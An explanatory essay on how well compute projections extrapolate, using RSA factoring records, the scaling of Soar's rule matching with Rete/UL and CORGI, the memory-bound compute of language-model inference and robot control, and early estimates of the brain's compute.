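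By the formula, RSA-240 should be 2.2 times as hard as RSA-768, but Thomé's figures fall from 1,500 core-years for RSA-768 in 2009 to 1,000 for RSA-240 ten years later. In *768-bit Number Factored*, Schneier quotes the RSA-768 team's own figure of almost 2,000 years on one core of an older processor, which would make the fall steeper.

Faster processors explain only part of this. The team behind RSA-240 also set a record for discrete logarithms, a related problem that a version of the same sieve can solve. Thomé reports that they timed their program on the hardware an earlier team had used for a smaller case. It took about 25 percent less time on a problem that should have been 2.25 times as hard, so better software and settings had made it three times as fast. The constant factor had changed, though the formula may well have described the growth correctly.

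The next records changed the constant again. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. By the formula, it is 2.6 times as hard as RSA-250, and Thomé told Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he would expect roughly three times. Lu used the number field sieve with open-source software that he and AI coding agents had adapted for graphics chips. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language report, the job took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one graphics chip, worth about $414,000, and Lu estimates that he made sieving ten times cheaper. If RSA-260 is three times as hard and sieving is ten times cheaper, sieving for RSA-260 cost about a third of what it would have cost for RSA-250 with the earlier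 software.

The current record is RSA-896. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Steve Weis of Anthropic factored it later the same month with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips. By the formula, RSA-896 is about 40 times as hard to factor as RSA-768.

The RSA-768 team also wrote that, since a 512-bit number had first been factored only a decade earlier, it was "not unreasonable" to expect an academic team to factor a 1,024-bit number within another decade. Nearly 17 years later, nobody has publicly done so, and by the formula it would still take about 30 times the work of RSA-896. Their estimate that 1,024 bits would be about a thousand times harder than RSA-768 may have been sound. The forecast failed because it also depended on how fast machines would improve and how much anyone would spend.

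Heinrichs and Januszewski's *cuda-mpqs* provides a longer test with a different algorithm. It describes a program for the quadratic sieve, an older method whose compute grows as exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)), again leaving out a correction. The program factored the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one H100 chip. Scaling that up by the formula gives about 470 chip-hours for the 155-digit RSA-155, and the real computation, in July 2026, took 701, about 50 percent more. That error is small for a 49,000-fold increase in compute, especially as the work moved from one chip to 64.

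Projecting the wrong algorithm can also cause a large error. The quadratic sieve factors numbers of up to roughly 100 digits faster than the number field sieve, but it is far slower at 250 digits. Anyone who timed the fastest available program at 100 digits and projected its growth law to 250 would overestimate the compute needed by a factor of several hundred.

### Simulating the full-size job

Boudot and colleagues planned their work from a sample of the computation instead of relying on the formula. Sieving splits into a very large number of independent tasks, so they ran a small sample of those tasks at full size. They then generated fake results with the same statistical properties, built a matrix from them and timed a few multiplications. For the discrete logarithm record, they used this method at the start of sieving to predict that the matrix would have 144 million rows at an intermediate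 stage, and the real matrix had 150 million.

Running a sample of tasks from the full-size job avoids most of the problems of extrapolation because the sampled tasks are as large as the real ones. Thomé considers existing software good enough to estimate the compute needed this way up to about 1,024 bits. The method requires a complete description of the full-size job, which nobody has for general intelligence.

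### Why short projections worked and long ones may not

The projection from RSA-240 to RSA-250 succeeded with a fixed algorithm, a growth law with decades of experiments behind it, and a target that needed only about three times as much compute as the largest measured run. The length of the step matters so much because of the o(1) term. Le Gluher and colleagues worked out a series of corrections to the formula, the first of which multiplies the exponent by

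1 + 4 ln ln ln N / (3 ln ln N)

Including only this correction raises the predicted ratio between RSA-250 and RSA-240 from 2.7 to 3.8. But between a 2,048-bit key, the length in common use, and RSA-250, it raises the ratio from 2 × 10^11 to 9 × 10^14.

Adding more corrections doesn't make the extrapolation reliable. For numbers of this size, the second correction lowers the exponent by more than the first raises it. Numerical experiments by Le Gluher and colleagues indicate that the series begins to converge only when N is about 100 billion bits long. They also give an invented cost function that belongs to the same asymptotic class as the standard formula but has a large correction. With the correction set to zero, the computed increase in cost from 512 to 2,048 bits is a factor of 2^28, while the true increase is a factor of 2^9.

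The real curve isn't smooth either. The sieve uses polynomials whose degree must be a whole number, and Thomé warns that moving from degree 4 to degree 5 can dramatically change the computation needed for a discrete logarithm. He sees hardly any justification for fitting the standard formula rather than a straight line or a quadratic, and he thinks "all bets are off" beyond 1,024 bits.

Others still extrapolate to larger keys. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 10^10 times the effort of factoring RSA-260, while the plain formula gives 9 × 10^10. He notes that his estimate depends on many assumptions, including the state of factoring algorithms. Thomé doubts that the number field sieve's strange growth law reflects the true difficulty of factoring, and thinks a breakthrough is possible.

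In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but no company has published one. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that even a proven algorithm of that kind wouldn't necessarily break today's keys. The algorithm's constant factor could be so large that it would beat existing methods only on numbers much longer than 2,048 bits.

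## Rule-based reasoning systems under a real-time limit

In the early 1980s, Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building Soar, a program they hoped to develop into a general intelligence. The number of rules in Soar was a natural measure of its size, and Newell took a real-time limit from human cognition. Over the next decade, their group timed Soar as it grew from hundreds of rules to more than 100,000.

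### Soar's decision cycle

A production system is a program made of if-then rules, also called productions, and a working memory that holds facts about the current situation. A rule fires when facts in working memory satisfy all its conditions. It can then start an action in the outside world, or add or remove facts, which may cause other rules to fire.

Soar uses a production system to choose what to do next. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a decision cycle with five phases:

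1. Input: information from the senses and from long-term memory enters working memory.
2. Elaboration: every rule that matches fires. Some rules draw conclusions about the situation, some propose operators (possible actions or steps of reasoning), and some evaluate these proposals. The phase ends when no further rules match.
3. Selection: a fixed procedure uses the evaluations to pick one operator.
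4. Application: rules that match the chosen operator carry it out.
5. Output: commands go to the motors or other parts of the system.

When the rules don't settle a choice, Soar treats the choice as a separate problem, which it can solve by, for example, simulating the result of each option. When it finds an answer, it creates a new rule, called a chunk, that gives the same answer at once in similar situations, so the number of rules grows as Soar works.

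Newell divided human thought into levels, each about ten times slower than the one below. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) lists about 10 milliseconds to access a symbol, 100 milliseconds for an elementary deliberate choice, one second for a simple sequence of choices and ten seconds to reach a goal. One Soar decision corresponds to the 100-millisecond level. In 1991, Soar made about ten decisions a second on a workstation, which was just fast enough. But it had only thousands of rules, and Rosenbloom and colleagues expected very large knowledge bases to slow it down. Laird now gives a stricter limit of about 50 milliseconds per decision.

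### Why matching is the bottleneck

Matching means finding the rules whose conditions the current facts satisfy. It can take 90 percent or more of a production system's running time, according to *CORGI* (Weitekamp, 2025).

A single rule can make matching slow. If a rule has C conditions and working memory holds W facts, the matcher may have to consider as many as W^C combinations. For five conditions and 100 facts, that is ten billion. Matching even one rule is NP-hard in sufficiently expressive rule languages, including most of the common ones.

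A large number of rules can also make a system slow, even if each rule is quick to match. This leads to the utility problem, in which learning makes a system slower overall. A new rule may let the system solve a problem in fewer steps, but each step takes longer because there is one more rule to match. If learning halves the number of steps and triples the time per step, the system takes 50 percent longer than before.

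To keep learned rules from slowing a system down, some researchers discarded rules that took more time than they saved, or switched off learning once performance peaked. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, objects that these methods prevent a system from learning vast amounts of knowledge and so defeat the long-term purpose of AI. He tried to make rule matching faster instead.

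### How Rete works

Most production systems use some version of Rete, an algorithm that Charles Forgy developed in the 1970s. Doorenbos explains it with a rule about toy blocks that has three conditions: x is on y, y is left of z, and z is red, where x, y and z can stand for any object. Rete first sorts the facts into a list for each condition, ignoring any that fit none of them, such as "B2 is blue".

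| Condition | Facts in its list |
|---|---|
| x is on y | (a) B1 is on B2; (b) B1 is on B3; (c) B2 is on the table; (d) B3 is on the table |
| y is left of z | (e) B2 is left of B3; (f) B3 is left of B4 |
| z is red | (g) B1 is red; (h) B3 is red |

It then combines the lists one at a time:

1. It joins the first two lists wherever y is the same object. This gives two pairs, a with e (y is B2) and b with f (y is B3), which it stores.
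2. It joins these pairs with the third list wherever z is the same object. The pair a and e needs B3 to be red, and fact h confirms that it is. The pair b and f needs B4 to be red, and no fact says so.
3. The rule therefore matches once, with B1 on B2 and B2 to the left of the red block B3.

Suppose the system now receives the fact that B4 is red. Rete compares this fact with the two stored pairs and finds that it completes the second one. An algorithm that started over would check up to 24 combinations. Storing partial matches, called tokens, saves work because usually only a few facts change between steps.

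Rete also shares work between rules. If a thousand rules begin with the same two conditions, it joins the two lists of matching facts once for all of them.

### Ten thousand learned rules

In 1992 Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell reported on Dispatcher-Soar, a system that queries a database to work out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems, far more than any other AI system had learned at the time. It learned them at a steady rate of one every 6.3 decisions.

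On ten separate test problems, the rules learned from the 200 problems cut the number of decisions by a factor of seven. But the average time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 rules. Together, these figures give a net speed-up of about five, so Dispatcher-Soar had not yet run into the utility problem.

Doorenbos and colleagues couldn't explain the extra time because the usual measure of matching work, the number of tokens created or deleted per decision, hadn't grown. They also asked whether a system with 100,000 rules was possible. Extending their straight line gives six seconds per decision at 100,000 rules and 48 seconds at a million. The second figure is nearly a thousand times the 50-millisecond limit.

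### A hundred thousand learned rules

For his 1995 thesis, Doorenbos ran seven Soar systems until each had learned more than 100,000 rules. Several people had written them for different purposes, and none was designed to test matching. The last column of the table shows how much faster his new matcher, Rete/UL, was than ordinary Rete when each system had 100,000 rules.

| System | Task | Rules learned | Speed-up |
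|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | putting parts on circuit boards | 105,015 | 86 |
| Dispatcher | sending messages | 113,938 | 44 |
| Merle | scheduling a windshield factory | 105,699 | 225 |
| Radar | classifying aircraft | 105,207 | 133 |
| SCA-Fixed | learning categories, same features each time | 154,251 | 162 |
| SCA-Random | learning categories, random features each time | 119,902 | 79 |
| Sched | scheduling jobs on two machines | 116,968 | 156 |

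With ordinary Rete, matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules in all seven systems. To rule out other causes, Doorenbos recorded 100,000 changes to each system's working memory and replayed them with different numbers of rules. Going from 10,000 rules to 100,000 made matching about ten times slower. In Merle, the slowest system, each change to working memory eventually took about 30 milliseconds. Dispatcher-Soar fired about 20 rules per decision. If Merle makes 20 changes per decision, matching alone takes about 0.6 seconds.

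Earlier research had suggested that Rete would hardly slow down as the number of rules grew. In programs with about 100 to 1,000 rules, written in the language OPS5, a change to working memory affected only 20 to 30 rules, however many the program had, and Rete ignores unaffected rules. In Doorenbos's systems, the number of affected rules grew with the total and reached roughly 10,000 on average.

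He attributes the difference to how people write programs. Programmers split a large task into small subtasks and write a few rules for each, so a given fact is relevant to only a few rules. Learned rules aren't organised this way. In SCA-Fixed, for example, every learned rule begins with the same conditions about the current goal. The OPS5 measurements were accurate, but hand-written programs were the wrong sample for predicting how learned ones behave.

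### Removing the wasted work

Nearly all the extra time went on checks that could not succeed. In the blocks example, suppose no facts satisfied the first two conditions together, so that Rete had no stored pairs. When the fact that B4 is red was added, Rete would still visit the place where it matches pairs with red blocks, and would find no pairs there. With 100,000 rules, each change to working memory caused an average of 14 useful visits and about 6,300 empty ones. Empty visits create no tokens, so the token counts for Dispatcher-Soar stayed flat as its decisions slowed.

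Rete/UL (UL stands for "unlinking") avoids most of these visits. When one of the two lists feeding a join is empty, the algorithm disconnects the join from the other list, so additions to that list no longer trigger a visit. It reconnects them when the empty list gains an entry. If both lists are empty, the join stays connected to one of them, because otherwise it would miss later matches. Disconnecting joins from the lists of single facts reduced the average number of empty visits to 175, and also disconnecting them from the lists of partial matches reduced it to about 0.5.

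The change reduced the constant factor and also slowed the growth of matching time as rules were added. In six of the seven systems, matching time no longer grew in proportion to the number of rules, and in SCA-Random it grew far more slowly than before. Doorenbos also ran SCA-Fixed until it had learned over a million rules and saw no significant increase in matching time. For the other systems, he made a deliberately pessimistic projection by extending any remaining growth between 90,000 and 100,000 rules in a straight line. Matching time would then double only after another eight million rules, or after 350,000 in SCA-Random.

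Rosenbloom and colleagues predicted in 1991 that the practical limit of thousands of rules might rise by several orders of magnitude within a few years. They were right about the size of the improvement, but they had expected parallel computers to solve the problem of accumulating rules, and Doorenbos got his results on a single processor. An attempt to run Soar's matcher on the Connection Machine, which had tens of thousands of small processors, failed because fully parallel matching could need exponential amounts of memory.

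### Limiting the cost of a single rule

Rete/UL lets a system run large numbers of rules that each take little compute, but one rule that takes a lot can still stall it. Tambe and Kalp (1992), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Production Systems with Linear-Time Match*, prevent this by restricting how the system represents facts. Under their "unique-attribute" scheme, each attribute of an object can have only one value. A state can't simply contain three blocks, because its "block" attribute would then have three values. The programmer has to put the blocks into a structure, for example by making B1 the state's block, B2 the block to its left and B3 the block to its right.

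A condition that starts from a known object can then match at most one fact, so the matcher stores at most one partial match per condition. The worst case for five conditions and 100 facts falls from ten billion partial matches to five. Because this limit is known in advance, the matcher can reserve fixed storage for each match, which made it more than ten times faster than ordinary Rete on Soar tasks.

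The restriction makes the scheme less expressive. Unordered sets are awkward to represent, and the programmer has to choose a structure that may make some problems harder to solve. Researchers have still used the scheme for complex tasks with 500 or more rules. But the time guarantee depends on someone finding a suitable structure for each new task, which is a drawback in a system meant to be general.

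Weitekamp's CORGI matcher (2025) keeps the freer representation but changes what the matcher stores. Suppose a rule needs five different objects out of 100. Rete would store every combination, which takes at least 400 gigabytes. CORGI stores only which pairs of objects satisfy each condition that relates two objects, so this rule needs ten tables of 10,000 entries. It then finds a match by picking a candidate for one object and working back through the tables to find the others. Weitekamp says that finding one match takes at most time proportional to K × N², where K is the number of objects in the rule and N is the number in working memory.

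Weitekamp compared CORGI with Soar on a rule for choosing an employee and a number of junior colleagues in other cities to send Valentine's cards to, with 50 objects in working memory. Soar took 3 milliseconds for one recipient, 800 milliseconds for two and 665 seconds for three. For four recipients, he stopped Soar after ten hours. CORGI took 2 milliseconds or less, even for five recipients. He chose the rule to be hard for Rete, but reports that systems that learn rules from examples regularly produce rules of this kind.

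The quadratic guarantee can't hold for every rule unless P = NP. For example, a single rule can express the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The rule has an object to find for each country and a condition for each border. A match is a valid colouring, and finding one is NP-hard. CORGI's tables would show which pairs of colours are allowed, but choices that are allowed in pairs may not all fit together, so CORGI would sometimes have to backtrack. The guarantee is more plausible for simpler rules, such as those whose conditions link objects in a chain.

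It also covers only the first match, whereas Soar fires every match during elaboration. Quadratic growth is still fast. If CORGI takes 2 milliseconds for 50 objects, it would reach the 50-millisecond limit at about 250. Later updates might take less time, but Weitekamp timed only the first match.

### Soar's speed today

Laird reports that Soar now stays within 50 milliseconds per decision even with millions of items in its long-term memories. Those memories have stored up to tens of millions of rules, facts and past episodes. Some agents have run continuously for 30 days.

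Soar's speed comes largely from the design of its memory. Matching gets significantly slower as working memory grows, so Soar keeps general facts and past experiences in separate stores and retrieves them when a rule triggers a retrieval. This keeps working memory small, but Soar may need several decisions to retrieve everything relevant, and its rules have to specify what to look for. Retrieving old episodes also gradually gets slower as they accumulate.

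*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) lists bounded time as one of twelve conditions that any system with human-level general intelligence must meet. Each update has to finish within some fixed time, whatever the system has experienced before. Šprogar's test times a new system on a batch of inputs, gives it a long series of random inputs and then times it again. To pass, the system must take less than twice as long in the second timing as in the first.

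Dispatcher-Soar shows how a system could pass such a test and still violate the requirement. After learning 10,112 rules, it took about 1.4 times as long per decision as at the start, which is within the limit. If that growth had continued linearly, it would have crossed the limit at about 27,000 rules. A finite test can't distinguish bounded time from slow growth. Šprogar accepts that this is true of his tests in general.

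He also requires every input to leave a permanent trace, which he notes would need a memory that grows without end. A system that did this and still updated in bounded time could not read its whole memory at each update. Soar's separate stores are one attempt to avoid doing so. He argues that bounded time is necessary mainly by analogy with the brain, which he says avoids slowing down largely through massive parallelism. The analogy makes bounded time a reasonable design goal, but he offers its necessity as an unproven hypothesis.

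### Projecting to human-scale knowledge

Nobody knows how many rules it would take to represent what a person knows, but Soar's learning rate gives a rough estimate. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second, the pace Newell gives for deliberate choices, for 16 hours a day over 20 years. At one new rule every 6.3 decisions, it would learn about 670 million rules. This estimate is probably too high, because everyday life is repetitive and Soar usually doesn't learn a new rule when it meets the same problem again.

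This extrapolates by a factor of 6,700 from Doorenbos's systems at 100,000 rules. On his pessimistic straight-line estimate, matching in Merle would take about 85 times as long as it did there. With 20 changes per decision, each decision would take roughly a quarter of a second on his 1995 workstation. SCA-Random, the worst case, would take around four seconds. A processor a hundred times faster would bring both within 50 milliseconds. With ordinary Rete, Merle would take over an hour per decision on the old workstation and about 40 seconds on the faster processor.

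The projection leaves out vision and hearing, which may need far more computing than choosing an action. Doorenbos also assumed that all the rules fit in main memory, and at one kilobyte each, 670 million rules would take up 670 gigabytes. He scaled up the number of rules but not the number of facts in working memory, and his result doesn't rule out individual rules that are slow to match.

The biggest unanswered question is whether a system with that many rules would be generally intelligent. Laird rates Soar on 15 capabilities he considers important for human-like agents. He gives it "yes" on eight (including operating in real time), "partial" on five (including language and learning from experience), and "no" on two (a sense of self and common-sense knowledge). In 1990, Newell had already given Soar a "yes" for real-time operation.

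Soar thus met its time limit decades ago but still isn't generally intelligent, and faster matching hasn't changed that. After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird writes that essential elements still seem to be missing. He can't say whether Soar merely lacks common-sense knowledge or whether its memories and learning methods can't handle it. If Soar only lacks the knowledge, the projection above helps estimate the compute required. If its design is inadequate, the number of rules is the wrong size variable, and the projection describes a very large system that still wouldn't be general.

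## The compute needed to run a neural system in real time

Soar has about 50 milliseconds to make a decision. A leading language model generates four or five tokens in that time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 91 tokens a second. The compute needed for each token is easier to predict than Soar's matching time, because a neural network does almost the same arithmetic whatever the text is about.

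### Arithmetic per token

Under the two-FLOP rule, a network that uses P parameters for each token needs about 2 × P operations per token. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for any one token, so P is far smaller than the advertised size. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only about 32 billion of them are active at a time, so a token takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^12 if the model used all of them.

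Attention adds to this. With n tokens in the context, each layer has to compare the new token's query with n keys and then average n values. If the query has d numbers, each of these two steps takes about n × d multiplications and as many additions. With L layers, the total is

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × P + 4 × L × d × n

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, with 80 layers and a d of 8,192. The first term is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP and the second, for attention, is 2.6 million × n. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds only 2 percent. The two terms are equal at about 53,000 tokens, and in a model of the same design with a million tokens of context, attention would take 19 times as much arithmetic as everything else. Developers can avoid much of this growth despite the lower bounds on attention, for instance by restricting most layers to recent tokens.

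### Why memory usually sets the speed

A chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply by them. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it could do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At the usual two bytes per parameter, writing one token takes only one operation per byte read, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

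A chip can process thousands of prompt tokens together, using each parameter thousands of times after fetching it once. It can't do this when generating the answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Companies avoid this problem by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. However, the chip must also read the stored keys and values for each conversation. In Llama 3.1 70B, these take up about a third of a megabyte per token of context, or 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens.

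The table shows this calculation for a server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory and can read 26.8 terabytes a second from it. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes.

| Conversations at once | Context of each | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 6.4 ms | 0.05 ms | 155 | 155 |
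| 15 | 100,000 tokens | 23.6 ms | 0.8 ms | 42 | about 640 |
| 300 | 1,000 tokens | 8.9 ms | 5.4 ms | 112 | about 34,000 |

These figures are upper limits, since no real server reaches the peak speeds of its chips and the eight chips have to exchange data. With long contexts, the server runs out of memory at 15 conversations, while its arithmetic units are still nearly idle. A budget in FLOP/s alone would overstate this server's capacity by a factor of about thirty.

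Fable 5's 91 tokens a second falls inside the range in the table, but Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size or the number of chips it runs on, so the agreement is weak evidence for the calculation. To run at this speed, very large models need to leave most of their parameters unused for each token. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and reading all of them 91 times a second at one byte each would take the full memory bandwidth of 76 H100s.

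We also cannot infer a model's size from how fast it generates tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so reading the large model's parameters once can yield several tokens.

### Longer reasoning and more agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the compute a task needs depends heavily on how many steps they write. On the AA-Briefcase test, Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task. Artificial Analysis put the total time at about 28.5 minutes, including about three minutes running tools.

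If Llama 3.1 70B could write 139,000 tokens in a single context, the parameters would account for 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP and attention for 2.5 × 10^16. With ten times as many tokens, the parameter compute would rise tenfold and the attention compute a hundredfold, so the task would take about 60 times as much compute in total. Writing those 1.39 million tokens at 91 tokens a second would take more than four hours.

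Ten agents working in parallel, each writing 139,000 tokens in its own context, would use ten times as much compute as one and finish in the same 25 minutes. They would get less than ten times as much useful work done, because they have to read each other's results and some of their work overlaps. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025 that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many.

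### What the extra compute buys

The gains tend to shrink as the compute grows. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5 percent, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute.

More recent models show the same pattern near the top of their range. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' overall index in November 2026 when set to maximum effort, but tied with its rivals at 62 when set one level lower. He also cites OpenAI graphs in which GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra mostly match the best scores of Anthropic's models at a much lower price. OpenAI chose those graphs, and prices include a profit margin as well as the cost of compute. Still, it seems clear that a given level of ability doesn't require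 a fixed amount of compute to run.

Whether the gains continue beyond a certain point may depend on training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) considers a model trained on tasks where it could write at most 100,000 tokens. In one case, letting it write a million tokens on a new task doesn't help, because it never learned to use them. In the other, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", its performance keeps rising.

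He measures it from a point N, the compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent. Using the largest task instead would let a single outlier distort the result. If nearly every training task took 10^17 FLOP and one took 10^21, the model would have learned very little about spending 10^21. Two numbers then describe what happens above N:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
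- The slope compares the actual gain with the gain that the curve below N would have predicted.

For example, suppose a model scores 60 with compute N, and the earlier curve predicts 70 at ten times N. If it actually scores 65, the slope is half what the earlier curve predicted. At that slope, gaining ten points takes a hundred times as much compute instead of ten times. An estimate based on the old curve would be too low by a factor of ten for a score of 70, and by a factor of 100 for a score of 80.

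Tillman thinks that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model R1, among the first reasoning models, had essentially no compute extrapolation. He thinks developers began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress. He also expects the ceiling and slope to improve. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

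Here, N corresponds to the largest sample run. A company that counts on reaching general intelligence by letting an existing model work for longer is relying on a projection with a large extrapolation factor. It can test that projection only on tasks where someone can judge the answers.

### How control speed set the size of Gato

Extra compute at run time helps only when the task allows time to use it. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, when some language models had hundreds of billions. DeepMind chose that size because it was roughly the largest that could control a real robot in real time, and expected the limit to rise as hardware improved.

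Suppose a robot arm needs 20 commands a second and each command takes ten tokens. The network then has 5 milliseconds per token. With 1.2 billion parameters, it needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a modern chip can do. But the chip must also read 2.4 gigabytes of parameters in those 5 milliseconds, or 480 gigabytes a second. A network a hundred times larger would need 48 terabytes a second, the memory bandwidth of more than 14 H100s.

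Google's RT-2 (2023), the first vision-language-action model, ran into this limit. Such models take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest and most capable version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and ran on four chips outside the robot. It could issue only one to three commands a second, far too slow for many tasks that involve handling objects.

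### How current robots keep up

Most developers responded by making the networks smaller and having them produce more movement per run. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, so it needs to compute for only about 7 percent of the time. But a robot that carries out the whole second before taking new sensor readings may react almost a second late.

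Many robots also stop between batches of movements while the network computes. A system called VLASH removes the pause by planning the next batch during the current one. It plans from the position the robot will be in when the current batch ends, which it can predict because those movements are already scheduled. Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* reports that robots finished some tasks 1.5 to 2 times faster and that the longest reaction delay fell by a factor of up to 11.8. An earlier version of the research gave a factor of more than 30, but those tests used slower chips and longer batches. VLASH predicts only the robot's own position, so an object that moves unexpectedly can still cause errors until the next camera image.

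Another solution is to use separate networks for fast and slow tasks. Keeping a humanoid upright takes fast corrections but little knowledge. HOVER, a controller from NVIDIA and its collaborators, does it with a network of 1.5 million parameters, as *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes. One pass takes about 3 million FLOP, so even a thousand corrections a second would need only 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s. A much larger model can then run less often to decide where the robot should go.

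Anthropic found in July 2026 that this division strongly affected how well general language models could operate robots. The models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. On LIBERO, a standard test with a robot arm, the best general model succeeded 5.5 percent of the time under direct control, compared with 86 percent for a specialised model.

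That gap narrowed within months. In one test by the evaluator Robocurve, Fable 5 put a block in a bowl in 5 percent of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in 95 percent. On an NVIDIA leaderboard for robot control, agents built on language models hold the top two places, with success rates of 86 and 57 percent. The specialised models just below them have 5, 8 and 27.3 billion parameters and succeed about half the time.

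The general models remain slow. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds before each movement. When Robocurve gave Anthropic's Opus 5 a bowl covered with a piece of paper, the model took seven minutes to put a block in the bowl, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

Some of this delay does not depend on the size of the network. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve let it adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at a time, instead of waiting for a new response after each one.

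| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average processing cost | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both versions used the same model. An estimate of the hardware speed-up needed, based on the original version's running time, would have been too high by a factor of four. Because each version was tried only ten times, the difference in success rates is less certain than the differences in time and cost.

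### The humanoid test of November 2026

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a larger test of whether general models can control a body. Nine language models operated a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and programs it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

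GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in the way. But the models got only five dishes into the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

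These results don't show that the models met a real-time limit. The conditions for success mostly describe an end state, such as the right sum on the abacus, which a slow robot can reach as well as a fast one. Laurente-Ticong notes that the robot moved for only a small fraction of each session, but her account doesn't make clear whether simulated time stopped while the models were computing. If it did, their speed didn't affect the score. If the clock kept running, the robot spent most of each session waiting, which is fine for using an abacus but too slow for catching a falling plate. The score is better evidence about planning and grasping than about the compute needed for real-time control.

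### Scaling up from the retina

Long before any of these systems existed, researchers tried to get the running compute of a general system from the one example they had. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It processes an image of about a million points roughly ten times a second, picking out edges and movement. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec knew that a program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes

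1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that number and got 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. That part of the forecast was good, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

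Moravec assumed that compute grows linearly with size, but he had only one sample run and so could not test this. The answer also depends on how size is measured. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has about 86 billion, so scaling by neurons gives roughly 10^12 instructions a second, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume. It is also hard to know whether the vision programs matched the retina, because they did only the part of its work that scientists understood. Any processing that nobody had noticed would be missing from the figure.

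### Counting signals between neurons

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joe Carlsmith instead estimated the brain's compute from the number of signals crossing its synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to reproduce them all in real time.

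Combining this with other methods, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. These estimates assume the software already exists, so they cover the compute needed to run a system but not how to build or train one.

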